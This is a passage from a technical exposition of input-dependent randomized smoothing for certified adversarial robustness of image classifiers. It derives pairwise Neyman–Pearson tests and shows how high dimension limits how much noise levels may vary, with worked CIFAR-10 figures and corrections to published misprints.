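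The radii remain unproved without the memory, even though no clashes were found. A point inside two differently labelled balls can receive only one label, so an overlap would have shown that at least one of the two certificates was false for the classifier without a memory. But checking for overlaps between test images is a very weak test, because it only detects whether widely separated balls meet, while an attacker can search for a bad input anywhere inside a ball.

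### Would any radius do?

Súkeník and colleagues regard this as probably the biggest problem. They argue that once the memory provides the guarantee, the formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is "just a random formula", and any other rule for choosing radii would be equally valid. They propose a deliberately naive alternative: classify with f, or with very light constant smoothing, and give every input the same radius. They say a radius of 4 or 5 would cause no clashes on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

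They give no measurements to support that figure, which may be optimistic. Balls of radius 4 overlap whenever their centres are less than 8 apart. In Súkeník and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiments, the noise level depends on an image's average distance to its 20 nearest training images. Their settings imply that this average is typically around 10, but only about 5 for the images with the closest neighbours. Some of those neighbours probably have different labels, so a few clashes seem likely.

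A much smaller constant radius, such as 1, is enough to show this. Two balls of radius 1 overlap only if their centres are less than 2 apart, so there should be few clashes, if any. Constant smoothing at σ = 0.12 has a standard accuracy of about 81%, so giving every image a radius of 1 would produce a certified accuracy of about 81% at that radius, compared with 27.6% for Alfarra and colleagues' search. The memory would provide the same guarantee for both figures. An undefended network would score even higher, although an attacker could fool it with tiny changes to any image not already in the memory.

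Alfarra and colleagues accept that the memory would work with arbitrary radii but argue that the results would be poor. With very large radii, new inputs would fall into old balls, where they would often receive wrong labels or lose most of their own radius. Very small radii would keep the answers accurate but certify little robustness. They think per-input smoothing gives a better balance between the two.

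This reply is unconvincing because the inputs in the test sets behind the published figures are so sparse that even large balls rarely collide. The naive rule is therefore barely penalised for its large radii. Súkeník and colleagues expect more collisions on larger test sets, because the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as the number of images grows. They say it shrinks as one over the square root of that number, but this is right only for data with two effective dimensions. With k effective dimensions, the distance shrinks as the number of images to the power −1/k. For k = 20, halving it would take about a million times as many images. Even a very large collection of ordinary images might therefore produce too few collisions to penalise the naive rule.

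A direct attack would distinguish the two approaches better. The tester would start with an empty memory and present each image only in attacked form, recomputing σ for every candidate perturbation. The undefended network with a constant radius would fail on almost every image. The per-input smoothed classifier would probably do much better, since its votes under noise reflect some real stability. Alfarra and colleagues report no such attack, and the number of images that would survive it cannot be determined from their certificates.

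## How to test two inputs that are smoothed with different noise

Another option is to repair the proof itself instead of using a memory to override the classifier's answers. We start with a single pair of inputs. Let x₀ be the clean input and x₁ = x₀ + δ a perturbed one, at distance a = ‖δ‖. The deployed classifier smooths x₀ with noise level σ₀ = σ(x₀) and x₁ with σ₁ = σ(x₁). Sampling shows that f returns class A on noisy copies of x₀ with probability at least p_A. The test must determine whether this bound guarantees that f also returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x₁.

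Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) derived such a test in *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* by generalising Cohen and colleagues' argument. They find the worst-case classifier for the pair, calculate how often it predicts a class other than A at x₁, and check whether that is less than half the time.

The test requires no samples at x₁, only the noise level there and the distance from x₀. Running the deployed classifier is easier for a single x₁, but because the test needs no samples there, a proof can extend it to the infinitely many points in a ball, provided that σ varies by only a limited amount within the ball.

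### The Neyman–Pearson lemma as a budget problem

We merge all classes other than A into one class, B. The base classifier f returns B on at most a share 1 − p_A of the noisy copies of x₀. The worst-case classifier returns B in a region whose probability under the Gaussian around x₁ is as large as possible, given that its probability under the Gaussian around x₀ is at most 1 − p_A.

Let q₀ and q₁ be the densities of the two Gaussians. The ratio q₁(z)/q₀(z) is how much probability under q₁ the attacker gains per unit of probability under q₀ by including points near z. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the attacker's best region consists of the points with the highest ratios, down to the threshold t at which the region's probability under q₀ reaches its limit.

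The proof is a swapping argument that compares the best region with any alternative whose probability under one input's noise is no higher. Every point that the alternative adds has a ratio below t, and every point that it leaves out has a ratio of at least t. The alternative therefore loses at least as much probability under the other input's noise as it gains. Cohen and colleagues prove a version that also covers base classifiers with random outputs.

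Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the lemma in 1933 for the statistical problem of deciding which of two distributions produced a sample. If the rate of one kind of error is capped, the same ratio determines the best decision rule. In smoothing, a pair of inputs is easy to attack when noisy copies of one are easy to tell from noisy copies of the other. Different noise levels make the copies easier to tell apart, even if the two inputs are almost identical.

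### Half-space, ball or outside of a ball

The logarithm of the ratio is

log(q₁(z)/q₀(z)) = d log(σ₀/σ₁) + ‖z − x₀‖²/(2σ₀²) − ‖z − x₁‖²/(2σ₁²).

If σ₁ = σ₀, the terms in ‖z‖² cancel and only the position along δ matters, which gives Cohen and colleagues' half-space.

If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, the negative term has the greater weight, so the ratio has a single peak and falls off equally in every direction. The points above a threshold therefore form a ball. If σ₁ is larger than σ₀, the ratio has a single lowest point and rises equally in every direction, so the points above a threshold are those outside a ball. This matches the shapes of the two Gaussians, since the narrower one is denser only in a limited region and the wider one is denser everywhere outside it.

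Completing the square gives the centre of the ball, and the same formula covers both cases:

c = x₀ + σ₀²/(σ₀² − σ₁²) × δ.

| Noise at x₁ | Where the worst-case classifier returns B | Centre of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| σ₁ = σ₀ | half-space on the far side of a flat boundary | none |
| σ₁ < σ₀ | inside a ball | beyond x₁, as seen from x₀ |
| σ₁ > σ₀ | outside a ball | on the opposite side of x₀ from x₁ |

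Suppose σ₀ = 1 and x₀ and x₁ are 0.5 apart. For σ₁ = 1.1, the centre of the ball lies 2.38 from x₀, in the direction away from x₁. For σ₁ = 0.9, it lies 2.63 from x₀ in the direction of x₁, and for σ₁ = 0.99 it lies 25 from x₀ in the same direction. As σ₁ approaches σ₀, the centre moves off to infinity and the ball's surface flattens into the boundary of the half-space.

### The ξ functions

Computing the probability of a half-space under a Gaussian takes one evaluation of Φ. The probability of a ball has no such simple formula, but statistics libraries compute it with the non-central chi-squared distribution. If d independent normal variables have standard deviation 1 and the squares of their means add up to λ, the sum of their squares has a non-central chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom and non-centrality λ. This sum is the squared distance from a fixed point to a random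 draw from a Gaussian centred √λ away.

Let F(λ, s) be the probability that this squared distance is at most s, and let F⁻¹(λ, p) be the value of s at which that probability equals p. Let D = |σ₀² − σ₁²|. The centre of the ball is σ₀²a/D away from x₀ and σ₁²a/D away from x₁. Dividing all lengths by the noise level at either input turns that input's Gaussian into a standard one.

For σ₁ < σ₀, the calculation has two steps. The first finds the radius ρ at which the ball uses up the budget at x₀:

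ρ² = σ₀² F⁻¹(σ₀²a²/D², 1 − p_A).

The second finds the probability of that ball at x₁, which is F(σ₁²a²/D², ρ²/σ₁²). Together they give the largest possible probability of class B at x₁, which Súkeník and colleagues call ξ:

ξ_>(a) = F(σ₁²a²/D², (σ₀²/σ₁²) F⁻¹(σ₀²a²/D², 1 − p_A)).

For σ₁ > σ₀, the inside of the ball belongs to class A. It therefore has probability p_A at x₀, and class B gets whatever lies outside:

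ξ_<(a) = 1 − F(σ₁²a²/D², (σ₀²/σ₁²) F⁻¹(σ₀²a²/D², p_A)).

The subscripts indicate whether σ₀ is greater or less than σ₁. For equal levels, the half-space gives ξ(a) = Φ(a/σ₀ − Φ⁻¹(p_A)).

x₁ is certified with respect to x₀ only if ξ(a) is below one half. In that case, every base classifier with this p_A returns A on most noisy copies of x₁, so the actual classifier does too. If ξ(a) is above one half, at least one base classifier with the same p_A changes its answer at x₁. The actual classifier may not, but p_A alone is not enough to rule out a change.

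In practice, the lower confidence bound replaces p_A. This enlarges the attacker's budget and makes the test stricter, so the test remains sound with failure probability α. The test draws no samples at x₁, so it adds no sampling error there, but it needs the exact value of σ₁ or a reliable bound on it.

Three misprints could mislead anyone who codes the test from the paper. The text sets the region's probability to 1 − p_A under the Gaussian around x₁, but it should be the Gaussian around x₀. The theorem that gives the two probabilities omits the "1 −" for σ₁ > σ₀, although the definition of ξ_< includes it. In the radius of the ball for σ₁ > σ₀, the numerator of the coefficient of ‖δ‖² is printed as 2σ₀⁴ − σ₀²σ₁², but it works out to σ₀²σ₁². The formulas for ξ above are unaffected because they use a radius calculated from the budget.

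The calculation also becomes numerically unstable when the two noise levels are nearly equal. For example, with σ₀ = 1, σ₁ = 0.999 and a = 1, D is about 0.002 and the non-centrality is about 250,000. Súkeník and colleagues avoid this by testing a σ₁ slightly further from σ₀ than the real one. This is safe because moving σ₁ further away never turns a failing pair into a passing one, but it can make the certified radius a little smaller.

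### The disc was almost the worst case

In the counterexample with the disc of radius 1 around the origin, σ₀ is 20 at the input (50, 0) and σ₁ is 0.25 at the origin. By the formula for the centre, the worst-case ball is centred 0.008 beyond the origin. The disc accounts for all of 1 − p_A, so the ball must have the same probability as the disc under the Gaussian around (50, 0). Its radius is therefore also about 1.

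The disc is thus almost exactly the worst-case classifier for this pair. At the origin, ξ is about 0.9997, so the pair fails the test. If the origin also had σ₁ = 20, ξ would be about 0.09 and the pair would pass.

### Two noise levels at the same point

Unequal noise can break a certificate even when the two inputs are identical (x₁ = x₀). A deterministic noise function gives identical inputs the same σ, so this case arises only as the limit of a tiny perturbation across a jump in σ. With a randomised search such as Alfarra and colleagues', the case can actually occur, because two runs on the same image may end at different noise levels.

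When the two inputs coincide, the ball is centred on x₀, so the non-centrality is zero and the distribution is central chi-squared. In two dimensions, the probability that a noisy copy lands within ρ of x₀ is then 1 − exp(−ρ²/(2σ²)).

Take p_A = 0.99 and a smaller σ₁. The worst-case classifier returns B in a ball that contains 1% of the copies at noise level σ₀, so

exp(−ρ²/(2σ₀²)) = 0.99,

which gives ρ = 0.142σ₀. Narrower noise concentrates the copies around the centre and puts more of them inside this little ball. At noise level σ₁, the share is

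ξ_>(0) = 1 − 0.99^((σ₀/σ₁)²).

The share is 4% when σ₁ is half of σ₀ and 22% when σ₁ is a fifth of σ₀. It reaches one half when (σ₀/σ₁)² = log 0.5 / log 0.99, or about 69, so σ₁ can fall to about 0.12 of σ₀ before the test fails.

For a larger σ₁, the worst-case classifier returns B outside a ball that contains 99% of the copies, with a radius of 3.03σ₀. Then

ξ_<(0) = 0.01^((σ₀/σ₁)²),

which reaches one half at σ₁ = 2.58σ₀. The same formulas give the limits for other values of p_A.

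| p_A | Lowest σ₁/σ₀ | Highest σ₁/σ₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 1.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.12 | 2.58 |
| 0.999 | 0.04 | 3.16 |

In two dimensions with p_A = 0.99, the noise may fall by a factor of about eight but rise only by a factor of about two and a half. Súkeník and colleagues suspected from their plots that a higher noise level at x₁ restricts certification more than a lower one, and these figures are consistent with that. Two dimensions are an unusually easy case, however, and for images the allowed range shrinks to a few per cent.

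With σ₀ and σ₁ fixed, ξ never decreases as the inputs move apart, so if ξ(0) is above one half, no input with that σ₁ can pass the test at any distance. If σ₁ < σ₀, moving x₁ further from x₀ brings it closer to the centre of the old worst-case ball. The probability of that ball at x₁ therefore increases, and the new worst-case ball has at least that probability. If σ₁ > σ₀, x₁ moves away from the ball that belongs to class A, so ξ again cannot decrease. In two dimensions at p_A = 0.99, a neighbour with a tenth of the noise always fails, although the constant-noise formula gives a radius of 2.33σ₀.

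### Why the radius never exceeds the constant-noise radius

Súkeník and colleagues prove that, for a given σ₀ and p_A, no noise function can extend the certificate, even one that lowers the noise wherever an attacker would want it to be high. Their proof is by contradiction, but a direct one takes only a few lines.

Let R_C = σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A) be the constant-noise radius, and let x₁ be any point further than R_C from x₀. Suppose f returns B everywhere beyond a flat boundary that is perpendicular to δ and at distance R_C from x₀.

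1. At x₀, this classifier returns B with probability 1 − Φ(R_C/σ₀) = 1 − p_A, so it is consistent with the observed p_A.
2. The point x₁ lies beyond the boundary. A Gaussian with equal noise in every direction always has more than half its probability on the side of a flat boundary where its centre lies, whatever its width.
3. The classifier therefore returns B on more than half of the noisy copies of x₁, whatever σ₁ is. The worst-case classifier does at least as much damage, so ξ(a) is above one half and the pair fails.

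Cohen and colleagues had already proved the fact used in the second step. They used it to show that smoothing a two-class linear classifier never changes its predictions. Here it means that two inputs more than R_C apart cannot pass the test, whatever the value of σ₁.

The result concerns only the distance at which ξ crosses one half. At shorter distances, ξ can be lower with unequal noise than with equal noise. For example, in one dimension with σ₀ = 1, p_A = 0.99 and a = 2, ξ is 0.37 for σ₁ = 1 and 0.27 for σ₁ = 0.5. Lower noise at x₁ can guarantee a larger majority for class A at these distances, but it can't guarantee a larger radius.

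Therefore, no certificate based on p_A alone can give larger radii than the early per-input searches did at the chosen noise levels, and a correct calculation may give smaller ones.

Sun and colleagues can use flexible noise functions because they require σ to be constant near the certified input. They instead credit their proof, which bounds how fast the class probabilities can change with distance, and write that proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma cannot allow reasonably flexible noise functions. But under their requirement σ₁ equals σ₀, and the Neyman–Pearson test gives the same radius as their proof. When the two noise levels differ and a pair of inputs fails the test with ξ above one half, no other proof from p_A alone can certify the pair, because the worst-case classifier is a counterexample.

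### What varying the noise can still gain

The comparison with R_C holds σ₀ fixed, but the designer of a noise function can choose σ₀ to suit each input.

The image in the earlier example had a constant-noise radius of 0.64 at σ = 0.5 but only 0.13 at σ = 1.0. If the rest of the test set calls for a single level of 1.0, a noise function that assigns this image σ₀ = 0.5 raises the upper limit on its radius from 0.13 to 0.64. Even if differences in noise at nearby inputs reduced that by a third, the remaining 0.43 would be more than three times the radius at σ = 1.0.

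So it is reasonable to choose σ₀ as the early methods did, by making σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A) large, as long as the certificate comes from a test that accounts for σ₁. An input gains overall when the improvement in R_C exceeds the loss from unequal noise around it. The improvement and the loss are connected, because a noise function that gives two images very different noise levels has to change somewhere between them.

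Súkeník and colleagues found such net gains on synthetic data in which one class fills a narrow cone, using a slowly varying noise function and radii derived from the pairwise test. In two dimensions, constant noise of 0.5 gave an accuracy of 94.3%. Varying noise with a base level of 0.5 enlarged the certified radii without changing accuracy, and a base level of 0.4 enlarged them while raising accuracy to 96.0%. In 180 dimensions, accuracy rose only from 71.3% to 72.6%, and in 400 dimensions it did not rise. The researchers designed the data to suit their noise function, so these results are close to a best case.

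## How little the noise may vary in high dimensions

In the two-dimensional example with p_A = 0.99, a pair can pass the test only if σ₁ is between 0.12 and 2.58 times σ₀. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, the limits are 0.970 and 1.030. If σ₀ = 0.5, an input whose noise level is below about 0.485 or above about 0.515 cannot pass, however close it is to the clean image.

Súkeník and colleagues call this the curse of dimensionality. Their theorem gives, for any d and p_A, a ratio of noise levels beyond which no pair of inputs can be certified.

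### Every coordinate measures the noise level

A noise vector has d coordinates, drawn independently with the same standard deviation σ, so it provides d observations for estimating σ. The relative error of a good estimate is typically about 1/√(2d), which is 1.3% for CIFAR-10 and 0.16% for an ImageNet picture of 256 × 256 pixels. A 3% difference in σ is almost impossible to detect from two coordinates, but can be detected fairly reliably from the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. Súkeník and colleagues compare this to a statistical test of whether two variances are equal. When the variances differ, more data make the test more likely to detect the difference.

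When x₁ = x₀, the worst-case classifier distinguishes the two noise levels by the length of the noise vector. For CIFAR-10 at noise level σ₀, the typical length is 55.4σ₀ and its standard deviation is only 0.7σ₀. About 1% of the noise vectors are shorter than 53.8σ₀, and with p_A = 0.99, the worst-case classifier can return class B on exactly those vectors.

At noise level σ₁, half of the noise vectors are shorter than 55.4σ₁. Class B therefore wins the vote when 55.4σ₁ < 53.8σ₀, or σ₁ < 0.970σ₀. If σ₁ is 0.9σ₀, the worst-case classifier returns A on fewer than one in a billion copies.

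The typical length grows like √d, but the standard deviation of the length stays near 0.7σ. The relative difference between typical and unusual lengths therefore shrinks like 1/√d. For large d, the limits on σ₁/σ₀ are approximately

1 ± Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√(2d).

### The theorem and its proof

Let v = σ₁²/σ₀² be the ratio of the two variances. The theorem has one condition for lower noise at x₁ and one for higher noise.

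- If σ₁ < σ₀, the pair fails whenever log v + 1 − v < 2 log(1 − p_A)/d.
- If σ₁ > σ₀, the pair fails whenever the same inequality holds with v(d − 1)/d in place of v.

The left side is zero at v = 1 and decreases as v moves away from 1 in either direction. The right side is negative but approaches zero as d grows, so in high dimensions even a small departure from v = 1 satisfies the inequality.

For lower noise there is also a simpler corollary. The pair fails whenever

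σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−log(1 − p_A)/d)).

The proof for lower noise has three steps.

1. Because ξ, the largest possible probability of class B at x₁, never decreases with distance, it is enough to show that ξ(0) is above one half. The pair then fails at every distance.
2. At distance zero, the worst-case classifier returns B inside a ball around x₀. Consider the ball of squared radius σ₁²d. It contains more than half of the copies at noise level σ₁, because a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom has mean d and a median slightly below d. If this ball contains less than 1 − p_A of the copies at noise level σ₀, the worst-case ball is larger and also wins the vote at x₁.
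3. A Chernoff bound limits the probability that a sum of many independent terms lands far from its mean. Here it shows that the ball contains at most (v·exp(1 − v))^(d/2) of the copies at noise level σ₀. Requiring this to be less than 1 − p_A and taking logarithms gives the condition in the theorem.

The proof for higher noise applies the matching bound to unusually long noise vectors. It also uses d − 1 as a lower bound on the median, which gives the factor (d − 1)/d. The corollary follows from the first condition because log(1 − y) + y is less than −y²/2 for y between 0 and 1.

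### The limits for image datasets

With a library function for chi-squared quantiles, the exact limits take one line of code. In the notation of the pairwise test, the lowest permissible ratio σ₁/σ₀ at distance zero is

√(F⁻¹(0, 1 − p_A)/F⁻¹(0, 0.5)),

and replacing 1 − p_A with p_A gives the highest. For CIFAR-10 and p_A = 0.99, the two quantiles in the formula are 2,892.6 and 3,071.3, so the lowest ratio is √0.9418, or 0.970. The table compares Súkeník and colleagues' thresholds with the exact limits, all for p_A = 0.99.

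| Dataset | d | Lowest σ₁/σ₀, from the theorem | Lowest, exact | Highest, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.924 | 0.942 | 1.059 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.961 | 0.970 | 1.030 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.004 |

For MNIST, a dataset of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, the corollary gives 0.920 and the theorem gives 0.924. For CIFAR-10, the two results differ by about 0.001.

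The theorem overstates how far the noise may fall. On CIFAR-10 it leaves room for a drop of 3.9%, while the exact limit is 3.0%. The overstatement is about 30% at p_A = 0.99, and this proportion hardly changes as d grows. Súkeník and colleagues describe the theorem's bounds as very tight, and the ratios are indeed close, but a designer needs to know the size of the permitted drop. Anyone choosing a noise function should therefore compute the exact limits.

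A higher p_A widens the range only slowly. For CIFAR-10, the theorem's lower threshold is 0.973 at p_A = 0.9 and 0.945 at p_A = 0.99993, the highest lower confidence bound that 100,000 samples allow. The exact values are 0.984 and 0.952. With a hundred times as many samples, the largest possible drop would increase only from about 5% to 6%.

### Distance uses up part of the room

A pair can fail even if its ratio is inside these limits, because the limits are for two inputs at the same point. When the inputs are at different points, the worst-case classifier can use both a noisy copy's position along δ and the length of its noise vector.

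For large d and nearly equal noise levels, these two measurements are almost independent. The position separates the inputs by a/σ₀ standard deviations, and the length separates them by about √(2d) × |log(σ₁/σ₀)|. They combine like the perpendicular sides of a right-angled triangle:

ξ(a) ≈ Φ(√((a/σ₀)² + 2d·log²(σ₁/σ₀)) − Φ⁻¹(p_A)).

This is the half-space formula when the noise levels are equal. At distance zero, it gives the approximate limits 1 ± Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√(2d). For CIFAR-10 with σ₀ = 1, σ₁ = 0.98, a = 1 and p_A = 0.99, the approximation gives 0.325, and the non-central chi-squared calculation gives about 0.32.

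Súkeník and colleagues consider a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999 and σ₀ = 0.5, for which constant noise gives a radius of 1.55. They say that certifying a radius of 1 with varying noise requires every input within that distance to have a noise level of at least 0.953σ₀. In practice the levels must be much closer to σ₀ than that, and the approximation can be used to calculate how close.

| Distance from the clean image | Largest difference in noise level |
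|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% |
| 1.0 | 3.0% |
| 1.4 | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.9% |

At a distance of 1, the limit is therefore about 0.970σ₀ instead of 0.953σ₀. Near the constant-noise radius, the noise can vary almost not at all. A designer who accepts a radius of 1 instead of 1.55 keeps about three quarters of the variation possible at distance zero.

### How the limits scale with image size

Two typical images are much further apart than the radius of a certificate, so the noise level σ can change more between them than within that radius. Súkeník and colleagues therefore limit how fast σ can change. They call a noise function semi-elastic with rate r if log σ changes by at most r per unit of distance. Within a radius R, σ can then change by a factor of at most exp(rR).

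They consider the same kind of photograph at increasing resolution. Distances between images grow like √d, and they argue that distances from images to the decision boundary do too. For the certified radius to stay proportional to those distances, it must be R = c√d for some constant c. The noise level σ must then also grow like √d, because sampling error limits the radius to a fixed multiple of σ.

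For the noise level to stay within its limits at distance R, rR can be at most about Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√(2d). Substituting R = c√d gives

r ≤ Φ⁻¹(p_A)/(√2·c·d),

so the rate must fall like 1/d. If two typical images are C√d apart, the logarithms of their noise levels can differ by at most

r·C√d ≤ C·Φ⁻¹(p_A)/(√2·c·√d).

The relative difference in noise between two typical images therefore falls like 1/√d. This is a necessary condition, and the real limit is stricter because of the effect of distance. Súkeník and colleagues derive the same powers of d from the corollary, although their last formula wrongly puts C under a square root.

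In the CIFAR-10 example, certifying a radius of 1 with σ₀ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.999 allows a rate of about 0.03. Two random CIFAR-10 images are roughly 20 apart, so their noise levels could differ by a factor of up to exp(0.6), or about 1.8. That range is useful, but the noise function can only reach it by changing at the maximum rate all the way from one image to the other.

Suppose the images are 256 × 256 pixels instead of 32 × 32, so that d is 64 times as large and distances are eight times as large. If σ₀ and the radius also grow eightfold, to 4 and 8 respectively, the rate has to fall by a factor of 64, and the two noise levels can differ by only about 8%.

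If σ₀ stays at 0.5 and the radius at 1, however, the rate falls only by a factor of eight. The greater distance between the images makes up for this, so their noise levels can still differ by a factor of 1.8. Researchers have mostly worked in this setting. Cohen and colleagues, for example, used noise levels up to 1.0 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The 1/√d law therefore applies to certificates that scale with resolution, not to comparisons of published results on small and large images.

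### Other proofs meet the same obstacle

Li and colleagues derived a certificate from the Rényi divergence before Cohen and colleagues published their tight radius. The Rényi divergence is a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, one for each positive value of a parameter called the order. Applying f to the noisy copies cannot increase the divergence. If the divergence between the two noise distributions is below a threshold, the two distributions of labels must therefore have the same most likely class. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes this threshold as the least divergence at which the top two labels could tie.

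Súkeník and colleagues extended this proof to unequal noise levels. At order 1, where the Rényi divergence is the better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence, the divergence between the Gaussians at x₁ and x₀ is

a²/(2σ₀²) + (d/2)(v − 1 − log v).

The first term depends on distance but not on dimension. The second term is positive whenever the noise levels differ, even at distance zero, and grows in proportion to d. Other orders give different formulas with the same structure.

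The second term also appears in the theorem, whose condition for lower noise at x₁ is that this term exceeds log(1/(1 − p_A)), which is 4.6 at p_A = 0.99. The Kullback–Leibler proof certifies a pair only if the whole divergence is below −log(2√(p_A(1 − p_A))), which is 1.6 at the same p_A. Between these values, the exact test is needed.

The Rényi proof is stricter than necessary, even at the best Rényi order. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes the original constant-noise version as sound but loose. For CIFAR-10 at p_A = 0.99, the Rényi proof stops certifying at a ratio of about 0.976, compared with 0.970 for the exact test. With σ₁ = 0.8σ₀, the Rényi proof gives no positive radius above 47 dimensions, and the exact test gives none above about 63.

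Changing the noise distribution does not remove the obstacle. *SmoothMix* (2021), a paper on training smoothed classifiers, proves a bound for any noise whose coordinates are independent and identically distributed with mean zero and a finite fourth moment. When two nearby inputs have fixed, unequal noise levels, the worst-case probability of the original class at the second input is at most C/d, where C is a constant independent of the dimension d.

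The proof uses a base classifier that returns the original class only when the noise vector's length is close to its typical value at the first noise level. At the other level, the lengths cluster around a different value and rarely fall in that range. One step of the printed proof uses σ² + τ² where it should use |σ² − τ²|, with σ and τ being the two noise levels. Correcting this changes C but not the 1/d factor.

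This theorem is more general than the one by Súkeník and colleagues but much weaker numerically. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 with p_A = 0.99, it excludes nothing unless one noise level is below about 0.7 times the other.

Estimating the runner-up's probability p_B separately, instead of setting it to 1 − p_A, does not help either. Súkeník and colleagues point out that the theorem works with any upper bound on p_B. A smaller bound widens the range of noise levels, but there is no reason for p_B to fall as the dimension rises, so the range still narrows. Averaging the network's class scores instead of counting votes also makes no difference, because the worst-case classifier always gives its full score to one class, and the two methods then give the same result.

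### Which certificates the theorem rules out

The theorem applies to certificates that use only p_A, measured at one noise level. The worst-case classifier it relies on changes its answer according to the exact length of the noise around one particular image. A network trained to recognise objects is unlikely to behave this way.

Real networks tolerate much larger differences in noise. Sun and colleagues' pretrained CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 86.6% at σ = 0.25 and 73.5% at σ = 0.5, which implies that it classified at least 60% of the images correctly at both noise levels. The theorem rules out proving this agreement from p_A when the noise levels are so far apart.

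A certificate can therefore avoid the limit by using more information about f. Suppose the noise function chooses among three levels. The defender could certify the clean image separately at each level, check that all three predictions agree and report the smallest of the three radii. Within that radius, the prediction is the same whichever level the noise function chooses. This certificate is sound if the three failure probabilities are added, but it loses the benefit of varying the noise. For the earlier example image with radii of 0.58, 0.64 and 0.13, it would report 0.13.

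The theorem also has no effect on pairs of images with equal noise levels, so Sun and colleagues' result for noise that is constant throughout the certified ball holds in any dimension. The noise level can change by any amount outside the ball, such as from 0.25 to 0.5 at its edge, without invalidating the certificate. However, p_A measured on one side of that jump cannot certify any image on the other side.

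## Repair by making the noise vary slowly

The pairwise test covers one perturbed input at a time, but a certificate has to cover every input in a ball. Súkeník and colleagues therefore require the noise function to change slowly, so that every input in the ball has nearly the same noise level as the centre. Bergstrom and colleagues place a similar limit on a neural network that learns the noise function from data. Neither method stores earlier queries, so the certificates do not depend on the order of inputs and remain valid after a restart. In high dimensions, however, these limits allow the noise to vary only a little.

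### Only two noise levels matter at each distance

If σ(x) is semi-elastic with rate r, an input at distance R from x₀ has a noise level between σ₀exp(−rR) and σ₀exp(rR). Súkeník and colleagues prove that testing the two ends of this range is enough, because a pair of inputs that fails at some noise level also fails at every level further from σ₀ on the same side, including the end of the range.

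Suppose σ₁ is below σ₀ and the worst-case ball contains more than half of the noisy copies of x₁. The ball must then also contain x₁. Lowering σ₁ moves every copy straight towards x₁, and no copy inside the ball leaves it, because a ball is convex. The ball therefore still contains more than half of the copies, and the worst-case ball for the lower noise level contains at least as many.

When σ₁ is greater than σ₀, the ball belongs to class A, and the pair fails if the ball contains fewer than half of the copies. If x₁ is inside the ball, increasing the noise leaves fewer copies inside. If x₁ is outside, the ball contains fewer than half of the copies at any noise level.

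The certified radius is the largest distance R up to which

ξ_>(R, σ₀exp(−rR)) < ½ and ξ_<(R, σ₀exp(rR)) < ½,

where the second argument is the noise level at x₁. As R grows, the inputs move apart and their noise levels can differ more. Both changes make the test harder, so a pair that fails at one distance also fails at every larger one.

With r = 0.01, the noise level can change by about 1% at distance 1, well within the 3% limit for CIFAR-10 at p_A = 0.99. With r = 0.05, it can fall to 0.951σ₀ at the same distance, below the limit of 0.970σ₀, so no CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.99 can get a certified radius of 1, whatever its σ₀.

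The earlier CIFAR-10 image with σ₀ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.999 had a constant-noise radius of 1.55. With a rate of 0.01, the noise levels can differ by up to 1.4% at distance 1.4. The test allows 1.7% there, so it passes. At distance 1.5, the noise levels can differ by up to 1.5%, but the test allows only 0.9%, so it fails. The certified radius is about 1.44.

### What a given rate costs

The high-dimensional approximation for ξ gives a simple estimate of this loss. Setting log(σ₁/σ₀) to rR and solving for R yields

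R ≈ σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A) / √(1 + 2d·r²σ₀²).

The numerator is the constant-noise radius, so the square root accounts for the reduction in radius when the noise varies. The table shows the share of the constant-noise radius that remains for CIFAR-10.

| Rate r | σ₀ = 0.12 | σ₀ = 0.25 | σ₀ = 0.5 | σ₀ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 98% | 93% | 79% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 93% | 79% | 54% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 71% | 45% | 25% |

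The loss grows with σ₀ because larger noise allows larger certified balls, and the noise function can change more across a larger ball. Súkeník and colleagues give the same explanation for why their method works better at low noise levels. At σ₀ = 0.12, no certified radius can exceed about half a unit, and over that distance a rate of 0.01 changes the noise by only 0.5%.

The formula also limits how much extra noise can increase the radius. As σ₀ grows, the radius approaches Φ⁻¹(p_A)/(r√(2d)), which for CIFAR-10 and r = 0.01 is 1.28 × Φ⁻¹(p_A). Even if p_A stayed the same, which it would not, raising σ₀ from 1 to 10 would therefore increase the radius by only about 60%.

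### Searching for the radius

The procedure estimates p_A in the usual way and then tests increasing radii until one of the two ξ values exceeds one half. The implementation first checks grid points 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, then searches the last interval more finely. Bisection would also work. The printed pseudocode returns the first radius that fails, which can overstate the certified radius by one grid step, so an implementation should return the last radius that passes.

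The main difficulty is that the pairwise test is numerically unstable when the two noise levels are nearly equal, as they always are at small distances if the noise function varies slowly. Súkeník and colleagues therefore set a minimum gap between the levels they test. For CIFAR-10 at p_A = 0.99, every σ₁ they test differs from σ₀ by at least 0.27%, even right next to the clean image.

The minimum gap depends on both p_A and the dimension, and was chosen by plotting the ξ functions and looking for irregularities. Attempts to make the method work reliably on ImageNet failed. On CIFAR-10, certification took 15 to 20 seconds per image, compared with about 15 for constant noise.

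### Noise from the nearest training images

A noise function for this certificate needs a proven rate, and it should give more noise to inputs far from the decision boundary. Súkeník and colleagues use the distance to the training data as a stand-in for the distance to the boundary:

σ(x) = σ_b × exp(r(D_k(x) − m)).

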